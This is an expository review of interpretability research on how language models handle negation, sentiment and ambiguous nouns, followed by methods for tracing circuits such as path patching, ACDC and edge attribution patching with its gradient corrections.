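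To compare the two mechanisms, Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the attention outputs at the last token in layers 10 to 18. The outputs promoted "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". A second language model then checked the ten most promoted tokens from each layer for words related to "not Y", and found at least one in more than 80 per cent of the prompts. The same procedure found words related to Y among the most strongly suppressed tokens in just over 30 per cent of the prompts. Both kinds of evidence were most common at layer 14. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both mechanisms but rely more on construction.

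The comparison is uneven because each prompt has 90 chances to produce a match (ten tokens in each of nine layers), and far more words count as "not in Asia" than as "in Asia". Some matches may also be unrelated to negation. "Solid" and "gas" often occur together, so a head that attends to "gas" might promote "solid" in an affirmative prompt as well. Running the same check on the affirmative prompts would show how much of the 80 per cent is due to negation.

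The distinction between promoting and suppressing words is partly a matter of description, because only the differences between logits affect the model's choice. Raising the logits of "solid" and "liquid" by 2 has the same effect on the choice among "solid", "liquid" and "gas" as lowering the logit of "gas" by 2. The promotion and suppression hypotheses differ only in their predictions about other words, or about what the model represents before it computes the logits.

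Zhou and colleagues also examined later MLP blocks in Llama, mostly in layers 17 to 25, using a sparse autoencoder to break the blocks' outputs into features. For a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe". They inspected about 50 features for each of 20 prompts and found only 13 that they could interpret as promoting an answer, spread over 8 prompts. These examples show that construction can happen, but not that it is typical.

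### Negated questions in current models

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, used a different kind of prompt, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which any city other than Madrid is a correct answer. They built 105,048 pairs of prompts from six datasets on facts, reasoning and images, using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means" as negations. For every question that a model answered correctly, they checked whether it gave the same answer when the question was negated.

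OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52.0 per cent of these cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7 per cent. The rates for six open models ranged from 37.4 to 71.1 per cent. These questions are unusual, and a model might treat the "not" as a mistake, so the figures may overstate how often models misread ordinary negations. When the models changed their answer, at least 87 per cent of the new answers were of the right type, such as another city.

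The more confident the open models were in an answer, the more often they repeated it. Models also tended to favour one answer for each type of negated question, and usually repeated the original answer more often when it was the favoured one. Yoon and colleagues take these patterns as a sign that models don't use their knowledge of the right answer to decide what to exclude.

### Two stages in Gemma

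Yoon and colleagues traced the mechanism mainly in Gemma 3-12B, using 1,540 pairs of prompts where the model had successfully changed its answer. They divided each prompt into groups of words. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", for example, "the capital of" gives the category of the answer and "Spain" determines the answer itself. They then patched only the part of the attention output that one group sends to another, four layers at a time. They measured how far this moved the log-probability gap between the two answers towards its value in the other prompt.

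| Route | Layers with the largest effect | Shift in the gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Negation to category words | 8–11 | 15.1 |
| Category words to last token | 22–25 | 21.9 |
| Other words to last token | 22–25 | 21.9 |
| "Spain" to last token | 28–31 | 15.6 |
| Negation directly to last token | – | 1.3 |

The negation therefore reaches the last token mostly through other words, much as the middle pieces of a long word relay information about the first piece. The category words relay some of it, but the group of "other words" affected the last token just as much. Each figure comes from a separate experiment, and Yoon and colleagues caution that the routes may not form a single chain. The late effect of "Spain" arose mainly because the last token attended less to that word, not because the word's contribution changed.

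Once the negation reached the last token, it changed the vector there in much the same way for every question. At layer 22, the change in a typical prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.853 with the average change. To test whether the model uses this shared direction, Yoon and colleagues subtracted it from the vector at the last token of negated prompts:

new vector = old vector − β · (average change caused by negation)

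With β = 1, the intervention restored the original answer in up to 48.6 per cent of cases, and its effects were strongest around layer 25. At layer 24, the share rose from 4.6 to 41.8 per cent. The direction is largely the same for "Madrid" and for the colour of a shirt, so it carries a signal close to "this is negated".

The result was weaker in other models. Removing the direction at layer 24 raised the share from 1.1 to 11.6 per cent in Qwen3.5-9B and had no effect in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. In Llama, the gap between answers instead shifted most at layer 13, close to the layer 14 attention that Zhou and colleagues found in the base version of the same model. This agreement is the best evidence so far that negation reaches Llama's last token in the middle layers.

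### Heads and neurons after the signal arrives

Yoon and colleagues then searched Gemma's layers after layer 24 for components that respond to the signal. They ranked heads by how much negation changed their attention, and MLP neurons by attribution patching, which estimates how much each neuron's change favours the new answer. The top 1 per cent of these neurons (3,533) accounted for 39.7 per cent of the total positive score, while the top 1 per cent of heads accounted for only 4.1 per cent of the total change in attention.

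To check the ranking, they restored selected components in the negated run to their values from the original run. Restoring five heads moved the gap between the answers by 21.4 per cent, restoring 256 neurons moved it by 24.7 per cent, and restoring both moved it by 35.2 per cent. Restoring random heads and neurons had much smaller effects. The combined effect is less than the sum of the two, perhaps because some of the neurons respond to the heads' output.

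According to Yoon and colleagues, some heads stop retrieving the original answer, others promote the category in general, and the neurons promote favoured answers within it. The clearest example of weaker retrieval is head 13 in layer 31, whose attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3 to 8.6 per cent in successful cases, but only to 17.2 per cent when the model repeated its answer. Restoring what this head took from those words moved the gap by just 0.8 per cent, so the head can't explain much of the behaviour alone.

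The other roles are harder to separate. Head 8 in layer 25 supposedly helps promote the whole category, so removing its output should lower every city's score. Instead, the removal made the original answer about four times as likely and the alternative less likely. The head also suppresses the original answer, and this effect may be stronger than its support for the category.

The neurons also suppress answers more than their description suggests, and suppression is their main effect, at least when they are amplified. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the change that negation caused in the 256 neurons, the original answer typically became nearly 4,000 times less likely. The alternative also became about three times less likely, so it gained only relative to the original.

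Strengthening the same components also corrected some failures. In 606 cases where Gemma had repeated its answer, doubling the neurons' change reduced the share of repeated answers from 100 to 58.6 per cent. Removing what five retrieval heads took from the answer words reduced it only to 94.9 per cent. The mechanism is therefore present in many failures but too weak. Zhou and colleagues instead explain the failures by a separate shortcut that overrides the mechanism. Both explanations could be true, because stronger late support for "Madrid" would require stronger suppression.

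### Where the accounts conflict

Yoon and colleagues present their study as a finer analysis of the two processes that Zhou and colleagues described. Both groups find that models make some answers less likely and others more likely, but they disagree about what determines which answers become more likely. Those answers should depend on Y if the model builds a representation of "not Y", whereas the same answer should become more likely whatever the question excludes if the model suppresses the original answer and falls back on a default.

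Yoon and colleagues have some direct evidence that the model favours a particular answer to negated questions. They trained a search method to find directions in the last token's vector that control which answer the model prefers within a category. Negation moved the vector similarly along these directions even when the original answers differed, and the movement favoured the model's most common answer to negated questions. But a cosine similarity of 0.853 means that the common direction accounts for at least about 73 per cent of the squared length of a typical change, so the remainder could differ with Y and carry more specific information.

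Differences between the prompts may explain much of the disagreement. A model could represent "not a gas" using the obvious opposites of "gas", "solid" and "liquid", but "the capital of Spain" has no such opposite, so a favourite city is a sensible answer when the prompt rules out that capital. Zhou and colleagues' prompts also name the thing to exclude, while Yoon and colleagues' questions require the model to retrieve "Madrid" before rejecting it.

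The two groups also looked at different depths. Zhou and colleagues found most of their evidence for construction around layer 14 of Llama's 32 layers, a little before the middle. Yoon and colleagues searched for components only after layer 24 of Gemma's 48. If Gemma builds "not Y" at a similar relative depth to Llama, they searched only layers that come after the construction is complete.

Transplanting the middle-layer attention outputs could show whether they promote "solid" or only suppress "gas". A researcher would save the output at the last token of "A substance that is not a gas is a" and insert it into a neutral prompt where "gas" is already very unlikely. Suppressing "gas" there would barely change the other probabilities, so if "solid" became much more likely, the attention output must be promoting it. Repeating the transplant from "A substance that is indeed a gas is a" would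 show how much of the rise comes from the association between "gas" and "solid".

The next step would be to change Y. If the model represents the options left after excluding Y, outputs from "not a gas" and "not a solid" should promote different words. If it uses a default answer, they should promote largely the same words. The researcher could make the same comparison with the capitals of Spain and Japan, and could subtract the shared negation direction from each transplanted vector to check whether anything specific to Y remains. Llama 3.1-8B would be the natural model to test, since both groups have already studied a version of it.

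## Interventions on sentiment and ambiguous words

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues traced sentiment to individual heads in GPT-2 small two years before Hatua's layer study, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). They used prompts such as "I thought this movie was perfect, I loved it. Conclusion: This movie is", in which the adjective and the verb were either both positive or both negative. To score GPT-2's answer, they subtracted the average logit of five negative continuations, such as "terrible", from the average logit of five positive ones, such as "great".

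### A direction for sentiment

Before looking for components, Tigges and colleagues searched for a direction in the residual stream that separates positive from negative words. The simplest of their five methods subtracts the average vector at negative adjectives from the average vector at positive ones. All five gave similar directions in the first layer of GPT-2 small, with cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99.

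Some of this information is present before any head or MLP block has run. When the researchers sorted the adjectives' embeddings into two clusters, the same split correctly classified every held-out adjective and 83 per cent of the verbs. The embedding may therefore already supply the polarity of common single-token words. For adverbs, the split was no better than chance at first but reached 84 per cent at layer 6, either because their polarity takes longer to compute or because clusters fitted to adjectives suit adverbs poorly in early layers.

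To test whether a model uses the direction, they patched activations along it and left everything else alone:

new vector = old vector − (old vector · d) d + (vector from the other run · d) d

Here d is the sentiment direction, scaled to length 1. When d was trained to change the model's output, patching a single layer of Pythia-1.4b this way reversed the prediction for every toy review and for 53.5 per cent of phrase pairs from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real film reviews. The direction from clustering reversed only 14.8 per cent of the Treebank pairs.

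The gap supports a warning in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) that one direction may not fully capture sentiment, partly because such directions vary with the data and how the probe is trained. Tigges and colleagues also suspected that their direction would split into more specific features. But training two dimensions instead of one lowered the figure for the Treebank pairs to 49.0 per cent, and training three lowered it to 39.4 per cent, so extra dimensions fitted to toy reviews didn't help with real ones.

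### Nine heads in GPT-2

Using path patching, Tigges and colleagues worked backwards from the output and found nine heads (counting layers and heads from 0).

1. Head 4 in layer 6 and heads 1 and 5 in layer 7 attend from the second "movie" to the adjective and the verb, and write their sentiment into the vector at "movie".
2. At the last token, "is", head 5 in layer 8 and heads 2 and 10 in layer 9 copy that sentiment from "movie". Head 2 also attends to the adjective.
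3. Heads 1 and 4 in layer 10 and head 9 in layer 11 attend from the last token straight to the adjective and the verb.

"Movie" is neutral and appears in every prompt, so the heads in step 1 meet the working definition of contextual integration. They don't adjust the meaning of "perfect", because nothing in these prompts requires it.

The route through "movie" is real but fairly weak. Patching the outputs that heads 1 and 5 in layer 7 send from "movie" to the readers in layers 8 and 9 shifted the logit difference by 7 and 4 per cent. Patching the same heads' outputs at other positions had no comparable effect.

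Tigges and colleagues found that the residual stream at "movie" mattered in layers 8 and 9, which contain the heads that read it. By layer 8, "movie" has its own copy of the sentiment, so patching only "perfect" and "loved" at that depth would miss the part of the effect that goes through "movie".

### What the 58.3 per cent measures

To check the circuit, Tigges and colleagues patched all of it at the adjective and verb positions with values from a prompt with the opposite sentiment, but only along the sentiment direction. This flipped the sign of the logit difference for 58.3 per cent of the prompts. Patching all directions at those positions flipped it for 97 per cent.

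The 58.3 per cent is the share of predictions that one intervention reversed. It isn't the accuracy of the sentiment direction or the share of GPT-2's behaviour that the nine heads explain. Measuring how much the heads explain would mean removing everything outside the circuit and seeing how much of the behaviour remained.

Counting reversals also exaggerates small differences near a tie. Patching only the sentiment direction reduced the logit difference by 54.8 per cent, while patching every direction reduced it by 75 per cent. The second patch reversed 97 per cent of predictions, which would hardly be possible unless 100 per cent means moving all the way to the opposite prompt's value, with a tie at about 50. On that scale, the one-direction patch took the average prompt just past a tie, so slightly weaker patches would have reversed far fewer predictions. The logit difference is a steadier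 measure, and by that measure the sentiment direction accounts for 73 per cent of the effect of patching every direction (54.8 of 75).

### Sentiment stored at a comma

Neutral tokens matter more in a harder task. Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and the text ends with, for example, "Jack feels very". They measured the logit of "excited" minus the logit of "nervous".

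At the second "Jack" and at "feels", the important heads attended mostly to the comma after the statement about Jack's taste in parties. Later heads copied the sentiment information from those two tokens to the last token.

The researchers compared the comma with the words before it by patching the value vectors that attention heads copy from each. They kept the attention patterns fixed so that the model couldn't attend elsewhere.

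| Patched positions | Change in logit difference (%) |
|---|---|
| Words before the comma | −38 |
| Commas only | −37 |
| Both | −75 |

The commas mattered as much as the phrases. They carry no sentiment of their own, but by the time the later heads read the information, half of the effect comes through them.

The model also relied more on punctuation as more irrelevant text followed each preference. In a version with a full stop after each preference, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. This ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 tokens of irrelevant text after each preference, and to 1.15 with 22 tokens.

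Real reviews gave a similar result. Tigges and colleagues selected Treebank sentences that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so its starting accuracy was 100 per cent. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the paper, reports that accuracy fell to 62 per cent when they removed the sentiment direction at every token, and to 82 per cent when they removed it only at commas. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Replacing the commas' entire vectors with an average lowered accuracy to 81 per cent, about the same as removing only the sentiment direction there, so most of what the commas contribute to this task seems to lie along that direction.

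### A neuron for "not hesitate"

The nine-head circuit contains no MLP blocks, but Tigges and colleagues concentrated on heads and suspected that MLP blocks play a large part in negation. In 27 short examples such as "You never fail", they measured the activation along the sentiment direction at the negated word in GPT-2 small. Its sign flipped between layers 1 and 10 in 78 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on how they had found the direction.

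One neuron in layer 3 responds to "hesitate" after a negation. The researchers compared "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate" and calculated which earlier components accounted for the difference in the neuron's input. The main components were head 0 in layer 1, heads 10 and 11 in layer 3, and the MLP block of layer 2. The layer 1 head attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if it is "not", but doesn't if it is "always".

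This fits the combination of a head and an MLP neuron that the first-layer weights suggested. It also begins earlier than the negation heads in layers 4 and 5. However, it is a single example. The researchers calculated the contributions without intervening on the components, and they didn't test whether the neuron affects GPT-2's predictions.

### Asking for the opposite sentiment

In *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026) studied a task in which copying the input's sentiment gives the wrong answer. A typical prompt is "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is", which should continue with "bad". They tested GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.2-1B with 200 word pairs for each of three prompt styles, and measured the logit of the correct word minus that of the original word.

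In GPT-2, heads 1 and 4 in layer 10 attend from the last token to "good" and push the answer towards it. Nguyen and colleagues call this the preservation mechanism. Head 7 in layer 9 and head 7 in layer 10 also attend to "good" but push the answer towards "bad". Where a head attends therefore doesn't determine which answer it pushes towards.

Head 5 in layer 7 connects the requested label to the answer. In the example above, it places 57 per cent of its attention at the last token on "Negative". The researchers used a transcoder, a substitute for an MLP block that breaks the block's computation into interpretable features. They found a route from the first MLP block at "Negative", through this head, to the MLP blocks of layers 8 and 9 at the last token. One feature in the first block responds mainly to negative words, so it may detect polarity. The later blocks combine the label with information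 about "good" to produce "bad".

The other models have heads with similar roles. In Pythia-410M, head 10 in layer 13 carries the label, and head 9 in layer 17 preserves the original word. The transformation depends more on attention in Pythia and Llama than in GPT-2.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the heads by multiplying the value vector that a head copies from one token by positive or negative factors of up to 1,024 in magnitude. The wanted word became more likely to win when they strengthened the vector that head 5 in layer 7 copied from the label, or reversed the one that head 1 in layer 10 copied from "good". Making both changes worked no better than the layer 7 change alone. The layer 7 head's stronger output changes the input to layer 10 and reduces the other head's influence there. By contrast, the three word-assembly heads in Llama-2-7B had a larger effect together than the sum of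 their separate effects.

They also asked GPT-2 to write whole sentences with the opposite sentiment to real reviews. As they strengthened the layer 7 head, the share of outputs that changed a classifier's prediction rose from under 50 to over 90 per cent, while the amount of editing changed by less than 10 per cent. In Pythia-410M, strengthening the corresponding head raised the share from 60 to over 90 per cent.

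These effects are large, but the heads were amplified and may do less at their normal strength. The logit difference levelled off at high factors, probably because GPT-2 rescales the vector before each component uses it, so one very large contribution makes the others negligible. None of the factors was zero, so the experiment doesn't test whether GPT-2 needs the head.

### One head in two circuits

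Three of the nine heads in the movie-review circuit reappear here: head 5 in layer 7 and heads 1 and 4 in layer 10. Their roles differ between the two studies. Tigges and colleagues describe the layer 7 head as summarising the review at "movie", while Nguyen and colleagues describe it as carrying the requested label to the end of the prompt.

Both can be described more simply as a head attending to emotive words, including "Negative", and copying their sentiment to a later position. The layer 10 heads also do much the same in both tasks, copying from the review's emotive words to the last token. This helps when the answer should agree with the review and hurts when it should disagree, so "preservation" describes their effect on one task better than it describes the heads. Some heads in Pythia-2.8b likewise copy from the comma at one position and from "Jack" or "feels" at another.

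A second version of the contrastive task supports this reading. Nguyen and colleagues added "not" to the end of the prompt ("Negative: This movie is not"), which makes "good" the right answer. Most of the heads that had opposed the right answer now supported it, and most that had supported it now opposed it. This would happen if the heads did not respond to the added "not" and kept promoting the same words while the right answer changed. Head 1 in layer 10, for example, still promotes "good". These heads are therefore poor candidates for the components that apply negation.

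### "Marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb"

The sentiment experiments change the emotive words or the requested answer. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) instead kept the same ambiguous noun and changed the word before it, as in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". Their 504 sentence pairs came from a dataset in which people had rated how related the two uses of a word were. Each noun appears in four sentences, two for each meaning.

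For every pair, they measured the cosine distance between the model's two vectors for the noun. They then calculated how much of the variation in the human ratings those distances explained (R²). The smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, reached an R² of 0.15, and the 410-million-parameter model reached 0.52. Agreement between people was 0.64.

They then used training checkpoints, 154 for Pythia-14M and 20 for Pythia-410M, to look for heads whose attention from the noun to the cue rose as R² rose. In Pythia-14M, the best candidates were heads (3,1) and (3,2) (heads 1 and 2 in layer 3, counting from 1). By the end of training, head (3,2) gave the cue 0.76 of its attention on average. Both attention and R² changed most sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

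But the cue always comes directly before the noun, so a head that always attends to the previous token would look the same as one that attends to the cue specifically. Rivière and Trott ran three tests to distinguish the two.

| Test | Head (3,2) in Pythia-14M | Head (3,1) in Pythia-14M |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the head's usual attention to the previous token | still favours the cue | favours the cue for part of training |
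| Insert words, as in "friendly sort of lamb" | attends mainly to "of" | still attends to "friendly" |
| Use a verb as the cue, as in "He polished the case" | no clear preference for the cue | no clear preference for the cue |

Head (3,2) passes the subtraction test but fails when the cue moves. It seems to be a previous-token head that attends somewhat more strongly to modifiers, though the subtraction test alone would have suggested that it responds specifically to word meaning. Head (3,1) still attends to the cue across the inserted words, but only when the cue is a modifier. Pythia-410M has more flexible heads, such as heads 7 and 14 in layer 1, which still attended to the cue when either its position or its part of speech changed.

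### Ablation and repeated training runs

Rivière and Trott then disabled the heads' query and key matrices, either by setting them to zero or by restoring their values from the first training step. With the matrices at zero, a head's attention no longer depends on which words are present, though the head still copies information from the positions it attends to. They compared the resulting damage with the damage from doing the same to other heads in the same layer.

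In layer 3 of Pythia-14M, zeroing the candidate heads' matrices lowered R² by about 0.03 more than zeroing the controls, or about 21 per cent of the model's intact score. The corresponding figure for restoring the early values was about 33 per cent. In Pythia-410M, intervening on the six heads that had done best across all the attention measures produced an extra drop in R² of only about 0.001 on average across layers. The extra drop disappeared in the last layer, where the model's R² was highest.

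The ranking by attention is the reverse of the ranking by effect. Pythia-410M's heads attend to the cue in the most varied sentences but individually have little effect, while Pythia-14M's heads follow narrower rules and have a much larger effect. Rivière and Trott suggest that redundancy explains this, since Pythia-410M has 384 heads and Pythia-14M has only 24. Ablating larger groups of heads would test this explanation.

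They also repeated the search for heads in nine training runs of Pythia-14M that differed only in random seed. The heads developed at about the same time in every run, but the head with the most attention to the cue was in layer 3 in roughly half of the runs and in layer 4 in the others. A claim about how attention to the modifier develops would therefore hold for all nine models. A head's location, however, may not carry over even to a model with the same design and data, and a claim that "layer 3 disambiguates nouns" would be wrong for about half of these.

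R² could also rise without the model choosing between the animal and the meat. A head that only copied the cue into the vector at "lamb" would bring "marinated lamb" close to "roast lamb", because the cues are similar. Rivière and Trott propose comparing "marinated lamb" with "marinated pork", which needs no disambiguation. If the heads behave identically on both, they attach modifiers to nouns in general. The measure covers only the noun's vector, so the results also don't show whether later predictions use the chosen meaning.

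### Three kinds of swap

The three studies change different parts of the input, and each change reveals some components and hides others.

| What changes | Example | What it can locate | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word | "perfect … loved" to "horrible … hated" | heads that carry the word's polarity to the answer | components that treat both words alike |
| The cue | "marinated lamb" to "friendly lamb" | heads that bring context to a fixed word | components that recognise "lamb" in both |
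| The requested output | "bad" to "good" as the right answer | components that read the request | components that process the review in the same way for both |

A head's response to one swap doesn't identify its function, because changes to different parts of the prompt can affect the head in similar ways. Head 5 in layer 7 of GPT-2 should respond when "perfect" becomes "horrible", and also when the label "Negative" becomes "Positive". The first swap changes the review and the second changes the request, but both replace one emotive word with another. To test whether the head responds differently to requests than to reviews, a researcher could phrase the request without an emotive word, such as by asking for "the opposite" or "the same".

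## Tracing the connections between components

Most of the experiments so far measured components one at a time, which produces a list of important heads and MLP blocks but doesn't show how they work together. Suppose that patching head A into a corrupted run recovers 0.4 of the gap to the clean run, and patching head B, in a later layer, recovers the same amount. Each head may write to the output independently, or B may only pass on what A sends it. Patching both at once would recover about 0.8 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. But heads often do some of both, and A's effect could also travel through a third head that isn't on the list.

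A list of components also leaves out how one head affects another. One head may supply information that a later head copies, or it may change where the later head attends. In negation, for example, an early head might mark "good" as negated for later heads to copy, or it might make later heads attend less to "good", much as Gemma's last token attends less to "Spain". *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that tracing edges can reveal routes across layers that a ranking of components misses.

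### Path patching

Wang and colleagues designed path patching to measure a single connection. Their version works as follows.

1. Run the model on an original prompt and on an alternative prompt, and save all the activations.
2. Choose a sender, which is one head, and a receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final vector that the model turns into logits.
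3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output replaced by its value from the alternative prompt. Hold every other head at its original output, and let the MLP blocks recompute.
4. Record the value that the receiver would take in this run.
5. Run the original prompt a last time with only the receiver changed to the recorded value. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

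Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 blocks every route that passes through them. If the logit difference barely changes in step 5, but changes a lot when the sender's whole output is replaced, the sender must affect it mainly through some other route.

This version of path patching doesn't hold the MLP blocks fixed, so a "direct" connection between two heads includes anything that the blocks between them do. That suits a study of heads, but it could hide the most important step in negation. Suppose a head brings "not" to the position of "good", an MLP block combines the two, and a later head reads the result. The method would show a connection between the two heads but not the block's role in it. To find the block, a researcher would have to hold the MLP blocks fixed too and treat each one as a receiver.

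Researchers can also patch many paths together. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) states a hypothesis about which paths matter and then tests it as a whole, using induction heads in a two-layer model as an example.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3 per cent of such prompts, and the average difference is 3.56. The alternative prompts had three unrelated names, so none of them was the obvious answer. Below, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0.

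The researchers worked backwards from the output. Patching the paths from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 to the final vector at the last token lowered the logit difference most. These "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy it. To check the copying, the researchers passed names through each head's output-value matrix and the unembedding. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to the names but lower their scores.

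The next receivers were the name movers' queries, which determine where the name movers attend. Four heads had a large effect through this connection. They attend from the last token to the second "John", and their output makes the name movers attend less to "John" and so more to "Mary". Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John". They don't copy "Mary", so a search for heads that write the answer would miss them.

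Further patches showed that the S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for its position. The researchers altered each signal separately and found that the logit difference was roughly

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

where P is 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it is reversed, and T is 1 if the name signal is right, 0 if it is random and −1 if it is reversed. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the name signal.

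Tracing back through the S-inhibition heads' values, and then through the keys of the heads that supply those values, revealed the rest of the circuit. The table lists the head classes in the order GPT-2 uses them.

| Head class | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | records that "John" came before "went" |
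| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction | 5.8, 5.9 and two others | second "John" | "went" | sends the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token | second "John" | steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token | "Mary" | raises the score of "Mary" |
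| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last token | "Mary" | lowers the score of "Mary" |

The other eight of the 26 heads are backups for the name movers. Two of them, 10.1 and 11.9, also belong to the sentiment circuit, where they copy emotive words to the last token.

Connections matter because the same head can serve different purposes depending on which components use its output. On a repeated sequence, for example, induction heads raise the score of the token that came next the first time, which would be "went" here. In this circuit, later heads instead use the induction heads' output to find where "John" first appeared.

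If GPT-2 uses this pathway to find the answer by avoiding the repeated name, it should also make more errors when both names are repeated. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", which repeats the correct name, the share of prompts where GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. The share was 0.4 per cent when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead.

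The circuit doesn't explain what the MLP blocks do. GPT-2 still did the task well when the researchers removed any single block other than the first, but it failed when they removed all the blocks after the first. The researchers left the blocks' role for later work, so the circuit doesn't show how GPT-2 recognises "Mary" as a name.

### Removing edges one at a time

Wang and colleagues had to choose each receiver by hand. The full graph of GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if the query, key and value inputs of each head count as separate receivers. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search with ACDC (automatic circuit discovery). As *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes it, ACDC tests the edges in turn and removes each one if the task measure stays within a set tolerance of the full model's value without it. The remaining edges form the circuit. Each test needs its own run of the model, so a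 full search of GPT-2 small takes tens of thousands of runs.

The tolerance determines how large the circuit is, but it doesn't show whether an edge matters. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 logits and three edges each contribute 0.05. ACDC can remove the first two it tests but must then keep the third, so the result depends on the order of testing even though all three contribute equally. Redundancy causes a similar problem. If either of two edges can carry "not" to "good" on its own, ACDC removes the one it tests first and keeps the other. The resulting circuit works, but it shows only one of the full model's two routes.

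### Estimating every edge from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids the separate runs by estimating the effect of each edge from a gradient, which measures how much the output would change in response to a very small change in an activation. The score of the edge from sender u to receiver v is

score(u → v) = (output of u in the corrupted run − output of u in the clean run) · (gradient of the output measure at the input of v)

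One backward pass gives the gradients for every receiver, so EAP scores all the edges with two forward passes and one backward pass, however many there are.

A researcher still has to choose which edges to keep. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports that simply keeping the highest-scoring edges often leaves components with no incoming or no outgoing edges, which can't pass anything on. The paper recommends a greedy search for connected edges instead. As with ACDC, the cut-off sets the size of the circuit.

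The estimate is accurate only if the output changes in proportion to the activation. It fails badly when a component is saturated, meaning that a further increase in its activation makes almost no difference. In an invented example, the output depends on an activation a as

output = 1 − exp(−a)

and a falls from 4 in the clean run to 0 in the corrupted run. The output falls from 0.98 to 0, a change of −0.98. But the curve is almost flat at a = 4, where the gradient is only 0.018, so the estimate is 0.018 × (−4), or −0.07. A component that accounts for nearly the whole output looks negligible. Starting from the corrupted run causes the opposite error. The gradient at a = 0 is 1, which predicts a change of 4 instead of 0.98.

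If a head at "good" already gives 99 per cent of its attention to "not", its attention is saturated, so a small change to its query has almost no effect, even though a large change could shift its attention to other tokens.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced a partial solution, EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients to average the gradient at several points between the two runs. In the example, dividing the change in a into five equal steps and averaging the gradients at their midpoints (a = 3.6, 2.8, 2.0, 1.2 and 0.4) gives 0.239. The resulting estimate is −0.96, close to the true −0.98.

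The example shows only the principle, because EAP-IG interpolates the input embeddings, not the activation a. The model recomputes everything from each mixture of the two inputs, so a needn't move in equal steps or even in one direction. (*CircuitKIT* also offers a version that interpolates the activations.)

EAP-IG did better with five steps than with two, and much better than EAP. But it beat a simpler method, which uses only the gradients of the clean and corrupted runs, on just one of the six tasks compared, subject–verb agreement. In the invented example, averaging those two gradients would give −2.04, more than twice the true effect, so the example is a poor guide to how the methods rank on real models.

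### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025) describes relevance patching, which takes as much compute as ordinary attribution patching but replaces the gradients. It starts from the output and divides the output's score among the components that produced it, layer by layer. The rules for this division can, for example, keep the total constant from layer to layer.

Relevance patching improves on attribution patching most for MLP blocks. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on the indirect-object task, relevance patching's scores had a correlation of 0.956 with the true effects from activation patching. The correlation for attribution patching was 0.006, which makes its scores useless here.

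This matters for negation because an MLP block is a likely place for "not" and "good" to combine. A search using ordinary gradients could find the heads that move "not" but miss the block that applies it. Yoon and colleagues' study of Gemma could have missed neurons in the same way, because restoring the neurons that attribution patching ranked highest couldn't reveal any it had missed.

### Where the error comes from

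The source of these errors is mostly the network after the component, according to Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They write the true effect of a patch as

true effect = g · δ + ½ · δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is the change in the component's activation and g is the gradient, so g · δ is the usual estimate. H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation, so it describes how the gradient changes with the activation, including the effect of every later layer.

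Earlier corrections focused on the component's own non-linear function. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of that function with the curvature of the whole network and found that the network's was 2 to 66 times larger. The two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the function's curvature gave errors above 750 per cent, which was worse than leaving them uncorrected.

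Zhang and Wang instead calculate δᵀHδ for the whole network, which takes one more backward pass but doesn't require writing out H. In the saturation example, the correction of −0.15 changes the estimate from −0.07 to −0.22. This is still far from −0.98, because the activation moves too far for one correction. They therefore also offer a version that divides the change into steps and corrects each one. With five steps, the estimate is −0.90.

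Their results on real models vary in the same way. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects across heads.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
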